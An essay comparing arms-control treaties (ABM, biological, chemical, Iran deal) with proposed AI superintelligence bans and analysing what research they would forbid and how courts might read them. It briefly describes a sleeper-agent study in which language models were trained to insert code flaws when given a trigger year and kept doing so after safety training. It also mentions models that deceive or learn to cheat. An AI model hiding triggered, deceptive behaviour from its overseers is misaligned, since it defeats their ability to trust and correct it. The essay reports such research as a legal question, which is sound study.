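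In practice, Congress settled the matter by refusing to fund tests that broke the traditional interpretation. In March 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, an influential Democrat on defence, accused Sofaer of repeatedly misrepresenting what officials had told the Senate in 1972 (Los Angeles Times, *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*). That September the Senate voted to limit SDI tests. Nunn said the treaty "means what the Senate of the United States was told it meant" (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’ System*). When the Senate approved another arms treaty in 1988, it attached a condition forbidding future presidents to reinterpret that treaty in ways that contradicted the testimony of government witnesses.

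### From "development" to "component"

Both sides in this dispute accepted that laboratory research was lawful, but they disagreed about which devices the ban on development covered. In 1987 Nitze, who had come to defend the broad interpretation, met John Rhinelander, a former colleague on the negotiating team who opposed it. They agreed that the central issue was what counted as a "component" of a missile defence, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

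The word "component" mattered because SDI's managers could test a device outdoors if they could argue that it was not one. They could make that argument by keeping the device too weak to stop a missile, or by aiming it at something other than a missile. One planned test, Zenith Star, would have put a laser in orbit and fired it at spacecraft. Officials also debated whether a launcher became a "hybrid" component because it carried a new type of sensor. A State Department paper objected that the engineers had put the sensor on the launcher merely for convenience.

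Measurable limits might have ended such arguments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987) proposed thresholds for the new technologies, and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov discussed a similar scheme with Nitze. Lasers would be limited by brightness, which depends on power, wavelength and mirror size. A limit low enough to stop a laser from destroying even one missile of the time would have been about a millionth of the brightness needed against well-protected missiles. Inspectors could therefore have made large measurement errors without missing a serious weapon. The two governments never adopted the limits.

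A similar problem arose because the treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles but did not precisely distinguish them from the defences it restricted, as the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains. In 1997 negotiators agreed on numerical limits for the speed and range of test targets, but the agreements never took effect.

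Smith's line between the laboratory and the test range nonetheless lasted for about thirty years. By 1990 SDI had carried out many legally ambiguous experiments but none that clearly broke the treaty. The most serious violation was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which was far too big to hide and which the Soviet government eventually agreed to dismantle. The United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*).

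### Silence on research in the Biological Weapons Convention

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They make the same promise about weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The ban does not mention research, and the convention neither defines "develop" nor has an equivalent of Smith's explanation.

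A British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1969 would have prohibited research "aimed at production" of forbidden agents, but negotiators deliberately left this out of the later drafts that became the treaty. Scientists making a vaccine may have to grow the same microbe as scientists making a weapon, and likewise measure how it infects people. Governments also wanted to keep studying defences against germs that an enemy might use, and they set up no inspectorate to distinguish medical and defensive research from weapons work.

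The Soviet Union ignored the Biological Weapons Convention almost at once and built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and could make tonnes of biological agents. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992. A better definition of development would not have helped much, because the convention prohibited industrial production of weapons on any reading. Its more serious weakness was that it gave nobody a right to inspect.

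The American controversy of 2001 is closer to the question of research. On 4 September the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in The New York Times on three secret projects:

- The CIA had built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, filled with harmless material, to learn how well it spread its contents.
- The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same. It produced only a harmless relative of anthrax.
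- The Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist the existing vaccine, because Russian scientists had published work on one.

Officials said that all three were defensive and lawful. Critics thought the bomb was the hardest to defend, because the convention's exception for protective purposes applies to biological agents but not to the separate clause on weapons and delivery equipment. Defenders replied that a device without a fuse or a live agent was not a weapon designed for hostile use. Government lawyers had disagreed about the project before it became public.

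The disagreement was never resolved, because no court or inspectorate had the authority to settle it. Six weeks before the report, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have given the convention an inspection system. Other countries had to decide whether to believe the United States' account of its purposes, and some could justify their own work in the same way.

American criminal law is clearer about research than the treaty is. A 1989 statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon. An amendment passed shortly after the September 2001 attacks also made it a crime to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, and listed "bona fide research" among those purposes. Legislators evidently thought that scientists who could go to prison needed more protection than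 the treaty gave them.

### Purpose and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as research, medicine, industry or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

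The second condition means that inspectors do not have to take a laboratory's word for its intentions. Nobody needs forty tonnes of nerve agent to test gas masks. For the most dangerous chemicals, in a list called Schedule 1, the convention adds fixed limits:

| Amount of Schedule 1 chemicals | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 100 grams a year at a laboratory, for research or medicine | No declaration or inspection |
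| From 100 grams to 10 kilograms a year at a facility, for research or medicine | Government approval, declaration and inspection |
| Up to 10 kilograms a year at one facility, for protective work | Government approval, declaration and inspection |
| Larger amounts, for permitted purposes | Only at one small, inspected facility in each country |
| More than one tonne in a country at any time | Forbidden |

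A university chemist can work with a few grams of a nerve agent without an international inspector's permission, and a country can still test its protective equipment against real agents. In 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that a military institute had made and destroyed a small amount of a Novichok-type nerve agent the previous year. A treaty banning all production of such agents would have forbidden this work.

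The convention has mostly succeeded against large arsenals. By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. It has done less well against small secret stocks. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined, and in 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. Assassins need very little, and the amount that a laboratory may hold for research could kill many people, though it would be useless on a battlefield.

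Definitions by purpose can also reach further than expected when a legislature writes them into criminal law. Carol Anne Bond, an American microbiologist, smeared toxic chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, since she had used toxic chemicals for a non-peaceful purpose. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out her convictions because it did not believe Congress had meant the statute to cover such a case.

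A treaty can rely on purpose without setting quantity limits, but outsiders then have much less to count when they check compliance. If a guidance system could fit either a nuclear or a conventional missile, the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons forbids making it only when someone intends it for a nuclear one (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons*).

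### Lists of activities in the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. None of the other parties trusted a general promise not to develop a bomb, so the agreement listed specific activities that Iran could not carry out.

One list dealt with centrifuges, machines that spin fast to enrich uranium for power stations or, at higher levels, for bombs. Better centrifuges would let Iran make bomb material faster once the limits expired. For roughly the first decade, Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium, and only in small numbers. It could study new designs on computers, but it needed a joint commission's approval before building a prototype for mechanical tests. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)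 could visit the workshops and count the machines.

Section T dealt with the design of the bomb itself. It banned Iran from designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, and from working on neutron sources set off by explosives. Iran could work on systems that detonate explosives at many points at once, and on certain high-speed cameras for studying explosions, only with the commission's approval and for non-nuclear purposes.

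The negotiators had a reason to name computer models. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Iran denied it. Much of the agency's evidence had come from other countries' intelligence services rather than inspections.

That history also shows why Section T was hard to verify. Engineers can run simulations on ordinary computers in any office, so an inspector would have to find both the right office and the right file. Yukiya Amano, who then led the IAEA, told Reuters in September 2017 that "our tools are limited". Iran had promised elsewhere in the deal to declare its activities or give the agency access, but he could find no such commitment in Section T. Russia argued that the agency had no mandate to police the section, and the American government replied that a promise nobody could check was empty.

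Until the United States left the deal in May 2018, the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits on centrifuges. In September 2019 Iran announced that it would no longer observe the limits on centrifuge research, and inspectors soon reported new machines. They could not give a comparable account of computer modelling. In 2024, according to Axios, American and Israeli intelligence agencies learned that Iranian scientists were doing modelling that might be useful for a bomb, but the agencies could not establish its purpose.

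### Which of these devices would work for AI

| Agreement | Where the line was | Who could check | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Field testing of a prototype | Satellites and radars | Lasted until the United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | "Development", undefined | Nobody | Secret Soviet production; unresolved dispute over American projects |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Forbidden purposes, or amounts above set limits | Inspectors | Declared stockpiles destroyed; small secret stocks remained |
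| Iran deal, centrifuges | Listed machines and numbers | Inspectors | Observed until the deal broke down |
| Iran deal, Section T | Listed design work | Disputed | Nobody could confirm compliance |

Smith's line would work poorly for AI if a legislature copied it literally. Engineers have to take an interceptor outdoors to test it properly, but they can test an AI model in the same building where they trained it. An interceptor that passes its tests is also only one missile, and producing more takes years. A trained model may already be the finished system, in which case a ban that began with testing would take effect only after the dangerous system existed.

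The reasoning behind Smith's line transfers better to AI. He put the ban at the first stage that outsiders could see, which happened to leave enough time to respond. In AI, that stage is probably a large training run, because it occupies many advanced chips for weeks. A ban starting there would apply before testing and, like the ABM Treaty, leave most design and analysis lawful. It would work only as long as dangerous systems needed large training runs. The history of the term "component" also suggests that developers would soon look for work just outside the definition, so a numerical threshold that inspectors can measure is safer than a descriptive term.

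Congress could hold the Reagan administration to the narrow interpretation of the ABM Treaty because the Strategic Defense Initiative needed public money every year. Private AI companies do not need annual public funding, so a legislature would need a regulator with its own power to stop a training run.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst model for an AI law because it does not mention research. An AI law should say whether researchers may make a dangerous system in order to study it, as AI safety researchers sometimes do. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the behaviour, and it often did not. If a statute banned "development" without mentioning research, a prosecutor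 could argue that the researchers had developed a deceptive AI, and they could reply that their work was defensive. The same dispute arose over the CIA's bomb.

Quantity limits look more promising, and computing power is the obvious measure. MIRI's agreement already resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention: it allows small training runs, puts larger ones under inspection and forbids the largest. But the comparison fails in two ways. First, a fixed compute limit gets weaker as training methods improve, whereas a gram of nerve agent doesn't become deadlier over time. Second, chemical inspectors can weigh the remaining stockpile, but a single copy of a model's parameters is as useful as a thousand, so a laboratory that held a forbidden model "for research" could lose control of it through one theft.

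Limits on quantity also don't restrict design. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, reported in 2022 that software they normally used to avoid toxic drugs had generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The chemical convention's limits in grams could not apply to a file of molecular structures, and a limit on training runs would not apply to an idea for a better training method.

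Only a list covers that kind of work, which is why MIRI's researchers wrote one. But most items on it are closer to Section T than to the centrifuge rules, since a person can work out a new algorithm on a few ordinary computers. Section T hindered honest scientists very little, because simulating a nuclear bomb has almost no civilian use. An AI list would hinder them more, because nearly every improvement in AI training has an innocent use.

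A short list of prohibited research could still be useful if its items were as narrow as those in Section T. Law-abiding laboratories would know what to avoid, and governments could act on a leaked document or a whistleblower's testimony without proving what the research was ultimately for. Judging by the Iranian centrifuge rules, the list of approved training methods in MIRI's agreement would probably be more dependable, because inspectors at a large run could see which method the developer was using.

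## What the proposed texts would forbid in practice

An AI company that wanted to obey a ban would have to apply its wording to everyday work. Suppose one company had to follow all five of the main texts: the British bill, the American bill, MIRI's agreement, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. Its staff plan to do seven things:

- test on isolated machines whether an unreleased frontier model can hack, to decide whether to release it
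- train a small model to deceive people, in order to study deception
- analyse the logs of a frontier training run to decide what to change in the next one
- design a tax advice product that uses an existing model
- make a model cheaper to run without changing its abilities
- publish a paper reporting that a new training method did not work
- have an AI agent run experiments on training methods

In the table, "controlled" means lawful only with an authority's permission or supervision. No court has ruled on cases like these, so the entries are interpretations of the wording. The British column follows ControlAI's May draft, and the MIRI column follows the draft published with the book.

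| Activity | British bill | American bill | MIRI agreement | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for hacking ability | Free | Forbidden if the model can hack | Free | Free | Unclear |
| Training a small deceptive model | Unclear | Forbidden | Free | Free | Free |
| Analysing training logs | Unclear | Unclear | Controlled or forbidden | Free | Free |
| Designing a product | Free | Unclear | Free | Free until launch | Free until launch |
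| Making a model cheaper to run | Free | Unclear | Controlled or forbidden | Free | Free |
| Publishing a negative result | Free | Free | Unclear | Free | Free |
| Having an agent run experiments | Forbidden if the agent chooses them | Unclear | Controlled or forbidden | Free | Unclear |

The two European laws restrict almost nothing here because they mostly regulate what reaches the public. The two entries marked unclear for the convention depend on whether the work could affect outsiders, which is hard to rule out when an agent can hack. If its exemption did not apply, the company would have to manage the risk, but nobody would face criminal charges under the convention itself.

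### Why the American bill depends on the model

The American bill would ban systems with certain traits, whatever their owners do with them. Besides hacking and automating AI research, the traits include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company would break the law by possessing a model with any of these traits, whether its staff were testing the model, building a tax product on it or making it cheaper to run. All three activities would be lawful with a model that had none of the traits, unless the separate pause on advanced development applied.

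A company may not know whether its model can hack until it runs a safety test, and a high score would show that it already possessed a forbidden system. The penalties cover reckless and intentional violations, so a company that did not expect the result might have a good defence at first, but a much weaker one if it still had the model a month later. Sanders and Casar want the new federal department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect some developers to keep such a model long enough to fix it. The safest wording would give a developer a fixed period in which to report the model and either repair or delete it.

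If the tax firm uses the model over the internet, it probably does not possess it. But the bill also forbids deploying a system with a listed trait, and on a natural reading the firm deploys the model when it offers the product to customers. The bill forbids funding such a system too. A court would probably hesitate to treat an ordinary subscriber as a funder, though "funding" is not obviously limited to investment.

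If the trait is as broad as Roll Call describes, the small deceptive model would be unlawful, and so would models like those Hubinger and colleagues trained. But nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, so a court would need to read the trait narrowly to avoid banning most language models.

A training log is not an AI system, so the ban on possession does not apply to it. Whether the analyst is "developing" the next model depends on when that model's development begins. The new department could settle this in its rules, because the bill would require companies to submit "pre-development plans" and get final approval before public deployment. If companies had to file a plan before analysing old logs, they would have to file for nearly all thinking about future models. A rule that applied from the new model's first training run would be easier to follow.

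### Measuring a skill and improving it under the British bill

The British bill distinguishes measuring a hacking skill from improving it. An evaluator is clearly measuring the skill if she runs a fixed set of tests once and gives the score to the committee that decides on release, and clearly helping to improve it if she uses the results to choose hacking exercises for the next round of training.

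Much good evaluation falls between these examples. A model that fails a hacking test may pass once someone gives it better tools, lets it try again or trains it briefly on similar tasks. Evaluators use these methods, called elicitation, because a criminal who stole the model would use them too, and a test without them could make a dangerous model look safe.

Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. That probably includes a model together with its tools, so an evaluator who builds better tools deliberately makes the system better at hacking. Under clause 7(3), intending some benefit would not be a defence. A court might decide that elicitation only reveals a skill the model already had. That would be sensible for better tools and repeated attempts, but less convincing for training on hacking exercises.

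The bill does not clearly define how large an improvement must be to count as "material". Under clause 13(2), an improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. But that definition applies only to clause 13, which deals with the precautions developers must take. Clauses 7 and 8 use the same phrase without defining it, though a court would probably apply the clause 13 definition to them.

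Government evaluators would have the same difficulty, because the bill binds the Crown. Clause 25 would let inspectors operate and test a company's system, but that power would not cover ordinary research at the government's AI Security Institute. ControlAI could solve the problem for everyone by adding a sentence that permits elicitation for a safety evaluation, provided that the evaluators destroy any improved version afterwards.

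#### Deceptive models, business agents and training logs

The manipulation skill in clause 5 is narrower than the American trait because it covers only deception likely to cause serious harm. It probably excludes a small model that hides flaws in code, but it might include one trained to talk patients out of taking their medicine, even if the model does this poorly, because clause 13(2) compares a system with its own earlier ability and not with the best systems available.

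The tax product would be allowed because it improves none of the listed skills. An agent that runs an online shop by itself and spends the profits on more computers is a fairly ordinary business idea, but its developers would be trying to improve the listed skill of acquiring money independently, and they could face life imprisonment under clause 7.

The analyst who reads training logs may only want the next model to be better at programming, which is not a listed skill. But clause 13(4)(c) requires the government to make rules about abilities that are "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in a listed skill. Programming is an obvious candidate, since a good hacker has to understand code. The analyst would therefore have some warning of the risk, which a prosecutor could use against her in a case based on recklessness.

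#### Agents that run experiments

Clause 6 allows an agent to run experiments for a researcher if she has specified or approved their aims and methods before each material stage. She may, for example, write a list of thirty experiments for the agent to carry out. If the agent instead chooses the thirty experiments and starts without asking her, its work meets both parts of the definition of "material autonomy".

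The harder case is an agent that proposes thirty experiments to a researcher who clicks "approve" without reading them. Clause 5 excludes "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when determining whether a system has a skill independently. Clause 6 does not have this exclusion, so her click might count as sufficient human involvement. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and could fix it by repeating the phrase from clause 5.

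The bill describes the accelerant as the "objective of enabling" AI systems to do AI research. A researcher who merely buys an agent could also argue that her objective was to finish her experiments. A court might well reject this argument, because she enables the agent to do the research by setting it to work.

### The presumption of risk in clause 8(2)

Suppose an evaluator measures a model's hacking skill for the release committee, which passes her report to the training team. The team uses the report to improve the model's programming skill, and the model also becomes much better at hacking. The evaluator did not intend this, so a prosecutor would have to charge her with recklessness under clause 7(1)(b).

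The prosecutor would first need to prove a substantial risk, but clause 8(2) lets the court presume one if the defendant's activities "have resulted in, or are materially connected with" a material improvement in a listed skill. The evaluator did not change the model, but her report helped the people who did, so the prosecutor could argue that her work was materially connected with the improvement.

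The prosecutor would then have to prove, without help from clause 8(2), that a reasonable person with her expertise would have treated the risk differently. Most reasonable evaluators would run the test and report the result, so the case against her ought to fail at this point. It would be stronger if she had failed to take a precaution the government prescribed, because under clause 8(3) that failure can be enough evidence of recklessness.

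Clause 8(3) applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but clause 8(2) has no such qualification. A prosecutor could therefore argue that clause 8(2)'s presumption of risk is conclusive. On that interpretation, a modest improvement in hacking would prove a substantial risk of superintelligence even if every expert witness disagreed. A British court would probably let the defendant challenge the presumption. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) that states must keep presumptions of guilt within reasonable limits and respect the rights of the defence.

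The evaluator might also point out that she used isolated machines. That may not help her much, because clause 8(4)(a) requires the court to disregard extra precautions designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. Isolation makes a dangerous system less likely to escape, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

### Why the defence in clause 22 has three conditions

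A prosecutor might not need to prove that the evaluator was reckless. Under clause 22(1), an individual who takes part in activities that contribute to someone else's offence "is treated as having committed the offence". If the company broke clause 7, the provision could cover the evaluator, the log analyst and many of their colleagues. The clause does not mention their state of mind, so they would have to rely on the defence in clause 22(2).

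A defendant has to show all three of the things that the defence lists, because each prevents a different excuse:

- She had no intention of taking part in activities that "would or might" contribute to an offence. If this were enough alone, the defence would acquit every reckless participant, because reckless people do not intend the result.
- She could not reasonably have known that she was taking part in them. This excludes an employee who suspected something and chose not to ask.
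- She took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part. This excludes someone who never checked what her work was for.

The last condition overlaps with the one before it. If an employee could not have known that anything was wrong, it is hard to say what further steps she should have taken, and a court would probably not require many.

The defence would protect a contractor who labelled pictures without knowing who would use them, but it would rarely protect the log analyst, who knows she works on frontier training and could reasonably have known that her analysis "might" contribute to an offence. Her best option would be to show that the company had not committed an offence.

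The bill also puts the burden on the defendant "to show" these things. British courts sometimes read such wording less strictly. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case in which the maximum sentence was also life imprisonment, most of the judges in the House of Lords thought that a similar burden should only require the defendant to offer some evidence for the defence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. If judges treated clause 22 the same way, an innocent employee would be much safer than the text suggests.

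### Logs, efficiency and failed experiments under MIRI's agreement

MIRI's agreement allows tests more clearly than the two bills do, because testing a model does not change its parameters. It also allows training the small deceptive model if the run stays below 10^22 FLOP, since a better understanding of deception does not make models more capable. Whether the other work is allowed depends mainly on the list of restricted research in Article VIII.

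The book's draft explicitly restricts work that makes models cheaper to run, though the November version would probably allow most of it. Analyzing logs to find a better training method is restricted, but analyzing the same logs for signs that the model had learned to cheat would probably be allowed. The treatment of experiments depends only on their topic and the size of any training runs, whether a person or an AI agent runs them.

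Publishing a failed experiment is harder to classify. Article VIII restricts "improvements" to the methods used to create frontier models, and a method that does not work is not an improvement. But the agency would classify research *activities* as controlled or banned, so a team that tests a banned kind of method is doing banned research even if the test fails. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would forbid sharing such research, including by publishing it. A practical reason to include failures is that if only one of thirty possible changes works, a rival could identify it from a paper that rules out the other twenty-nine.

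An American law against publication would face a constitutional objection that the country has never fully resolved for nuclear weapons. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The case might have let the Supreme Court decide whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to the notes to the book's draft, but the government dropped it as moot first. The government would have a much weaker reason to restrict a paper reporting that an AI training method failed than to restrict the design of a hydrogen bomb.

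### Whether today's models already automate AI research

Whether the American bill forbids the company's agent depends largely on whether the agent can automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Schlangen argues in Reason that leading models already can. He accepts that people could debate whether METR's figures show research "greatly" accelerating, but says that "automate" has no such qualifier, and the sponsors use that word to describe today's models.

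METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI use. If the rate rose from one unit a year to two, and AI use accounts for more than half of the extra unit, then the rate without it would have been between 1 and 1.5. So AI use has made progress between a third faster and twice as fast. Most people would call a doubling great but might hesitate to say the same of a one-third increase. The estimate also concerns the models' improvement on one kind of task, which is not quite the same as the speed of research.

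Whether today's models "automate" research depends on how much of the process a system has to handle. If any part is enough, the trait covers simple programs that nobody regards as a danger and that have chosen training settings for years. If a system must handle the whole process, no company has reported one that qualifies. A court might require a substantial share, as the British bill does with the phrase "to a substantial extent". A prosecutor would then have to show what share of the work a model can do by itself, which METR's estimate of the rate of progress does not measure.

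Schlangen is right that the bill might outlaw the best current models, but it is less certain than he suggests that "automate" covers them. A prosecutor may find "greatly accelerate" easier to prove, because it does not require the system to do any complete part of the research alone. If models keep improving at the rate METR found, one released in 2027 could fit the bill's description much more clearly than today's models do.

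The trait also describes what a system can do, not where people use it. A bank that uses a leading model to maintain its payment software has a system with the same capacity as the one in the AI laboratory, even if nobody at the bank has trained a model. Unless the bill exempts such users, it would also forbid the bank to deploy the model.

### What fair notice requires

People need to be able to find out what the criminal law forbids before they act. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires this, and courts can strike down a law that is too vague. The Supreme Court explained in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) that a law fails if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". A vague law also lets police and prosecutors decide for themselves whom to charge.

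In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with certain earlier convictions. That part covered crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was, and the Court had already tried four times to make this test workable. The Court said that a law can usually have a jury judge the risk of what the defendant actually did.

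The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence in the American bill has a similar weakness to the law in *Johnson*, because people must imagine how a trait might contribute to a system that does not exist. The list of six traits makes the bill more definite. An engineer can test whether a model breaks into computers, so a court would probably uphold a conviction for keeping one that plainly does. A conviction based on "greatly accelerate" would be easier to challenge. Under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a defendant usually cannot challenge a law that clearly covers her own conduct by arguing that it is vague for other people. A company that openly set out to build a superintelligence would therefore get little help from the vagueness doctrine.

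#### Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, forbids states from convicting people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to mean that the law must define offences clearly enough for people to foresee what will make them liable, if necessary with a lawyer's advice.

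The court does not require complete precision, and it expects professionals to be careful. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C, and French courts had disagreed about whether some of them were medicines, which only pharmacies could sell. The manager still lost because the European court thought a professional who took proper advice should have recognised the risk of prosecution. The court would be even less lenient with a large AI company. It might be more lenient with a graduate student, though she too would have to take advice if the law made the risk obvious.

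British courts have also accepted fairly general standards. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors convicted of manslaughter after failing to treat a patient's infection argued that the crime was too uncertain for Article 7, because it depends on whether a jury thinks the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Clause 8's standard of a reasonable person with the same expertise would probably survive a similar challenge.

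If part of the British bill broke Article 7, the Human Rights Act 1998 would require judges to interpret it compatibly with the Convention if possible. Otherwise, they could declare it incompatible but, unlike an American court, could not strike it down. The law would remain in force until Parliament or ministers changed it, so getting the wording right at the start matters more in Britain.

### How a mental element narrows a vague offence

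A requirement of intent can keep a vague law from being struck down, because someone who means to do what the law forbids is not caught by surprise. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), a Georgia sheriff had beaten a Black prisoner, Robert Hall, to death. Federal prosecutors charged him under a law against wilfully depriving people of their constitutional rights. The sheriff argued that nobody could know in advance everything the Constitution protects. The leading opinion upheld the law by interpreting "wilfully" to require an intention to deprive someone of a definite right.

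A legislature could use the same method for AI. If a statute covered only people who intended to create a superintelligence, the tax firm and the student studying deception would no longer need to worry about most of its vague terms. But the intended result must be reasonably well defined. A law against knowingly developing a system that "could lead to" superintelligence would still leave people unsure what they would have to know to break it.

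The British bill uses intent in two ways. Under clause 7(1)(a), a person must intentionally engage in activities "designed" to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, which suggests some connection with the forbidden aim. Under clause 14, the person need only intentionally engage in activities that fit the definition of an accelerant. On a natural reading, they must mean to give an AI agent control of the experiments but need not know that the law calls this an accelerant. This intent requirement would therefore protect someone who left an agent running by mistake, but not someone who misunderstood the definition.

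The recklessness requirement narrows the British offence less than it might appear to. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords held that reckless criminal damage requires the defendant to be aware of the risk. Clause 8 also covers a person who failed to consider the risk properly, which is closer to negligence. ControlAI has a good reason for this choice, because a company should not escape liability by refusing to think about superintelligence. However, a junior engineer could commit a very serious crime without realising that the risk existed. A lower maximum sentence for people who failed to notice the risk would reduce this problem while still giving companies a reason to look for risks.

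### Defining superintelligence by its outcome

Three of the five texts have something like an outcome-based definition, which Hernandez criticises in her essay on AGI bans for giving a regulator nothing to check until the harm occurs. Under the British bill, the question is whether a system could seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, the government and other authorities. The American bill includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and MIRI's agreement refers to the destruction of humanity. All three are better than a rule that applies only after the harm occurs, because they depend on what a system *could* do. But nobody can safely test that capability directly, so a court would have to rely on experts who extrapolate from smaller tests.

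The drafters seem to have understood this, because none of the three texts relies on its main definition alone. MIRI adds compute limits. The two bills add precursors, which are easier to test for than the ability to overthrow a government. A prosecutor who can show that a company deliberately trained a model to hack does not have to prove that the model could defeat the army. The main definition would matter mostly where a system was dangerous in a way that the lists did not cover.

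This arrangement answers much of Hernandez's objection, but what the law forbids then depends mostly on the lists. Unlike an outcome-based definition, the lists can miss a dangerous system that has none of the listed traits, and they will cover many harmless systems that have one. A legislature could reasonably keep both, using the outcome to explain the law's purpose and the lists to specify what people must avoid.

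### How regulations and advance rulings could help

ControlAI's draft leaves much of the detail to regulations. Under clause 13(3), the government may prescribe test methods and thresholds that count as evidence of a material improvement. Evaluators could then compare their results with a published threshold, but it would be "not conclusive", so a court could still convict someone whose model stayed below it. A stronger version would guarantee that anyone who stays below the threshold and follows the prescribed precautions commits no offence.

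The government would also have to explain its precautions to Parliament, including which threats they address and why it thinks they restrict no more work than necessary. It would have to review this explanation at least every six months. This is a useful check on rules that might otherwise grow too broad, and the published reasoning would help companies interpret them.

The act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, the final step in making a British statute. The draft sets no deadline for the regulations that list precursor skills, and until they exist, courts could apply only the general definition of superintelligence. The government would have six months to set up a system for reporting accidental results without fear of prosecution, so a team that stumbled on a forbidden improvement in the fourth month might have no protected way to report it. Parliament could avoid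 both problems by delaying the offences until the regulations were ready.

New items on a list would apply only to later conduct, because Article 7 rules out retrospective crimes. But the bill treats continuing work as a new offence each day, so a lawful project could become criminal as soon as a new item took effect. A short transition period would give staff time to shut the project down or ask whether the item applied to them.

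An advance ruling on whether a planned activity is lawful can answer questions that a list leaves open. American exporters can already ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify a product or give an advisory opinion. MIRI's Research Controls division would answer similar questions from researchers, and the American department could comment on pre-development plans. The British draft has no equivalent.

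A ruling protects a researcher only if prosecutors and courts have to respect it. MIRI's division would be an international body, so national statutes would need to exempt anyone who follows its advice from criminal liability. The ruling would also cover only the facts the researcher described. If a team asked about making a model cheaper to run and then found that its method made the model much better at hacking, it would have to ask for a new ruling.

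Rulings on individual projects could be slow, and companies would not want rivals to read about their plans. Regulators could partly avoid these problems by publishing answers to hypothetical cases, as the European Commission did with its example of face recognition at a carnival. A page of such examples on elicitation, log analysis and approving an agent's experiments would settle many of the doubts the British bill leaves, if the law required courts to follow it.

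## Whether a ban on research activity can be enforced

Clear rules and published examples help people who want to obey the law, but a government also has to find those who break it. Its ability to do so depends largely on the traces their work leaves.

A large training run leaves plenty of evidence. In a 2025 talk, Scher pointed out that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Companies also often announce where their large data centres are.

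Design work and the analysis of results may leave almost no trace. A researcher can work out a new training method on paper, and an analyst can study test scores on a laptop.

Testing an idea may not take much equipment either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used in the original experiments behind 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. MIRI's agreement would let anyone use 250 times as much in one training run without permission.

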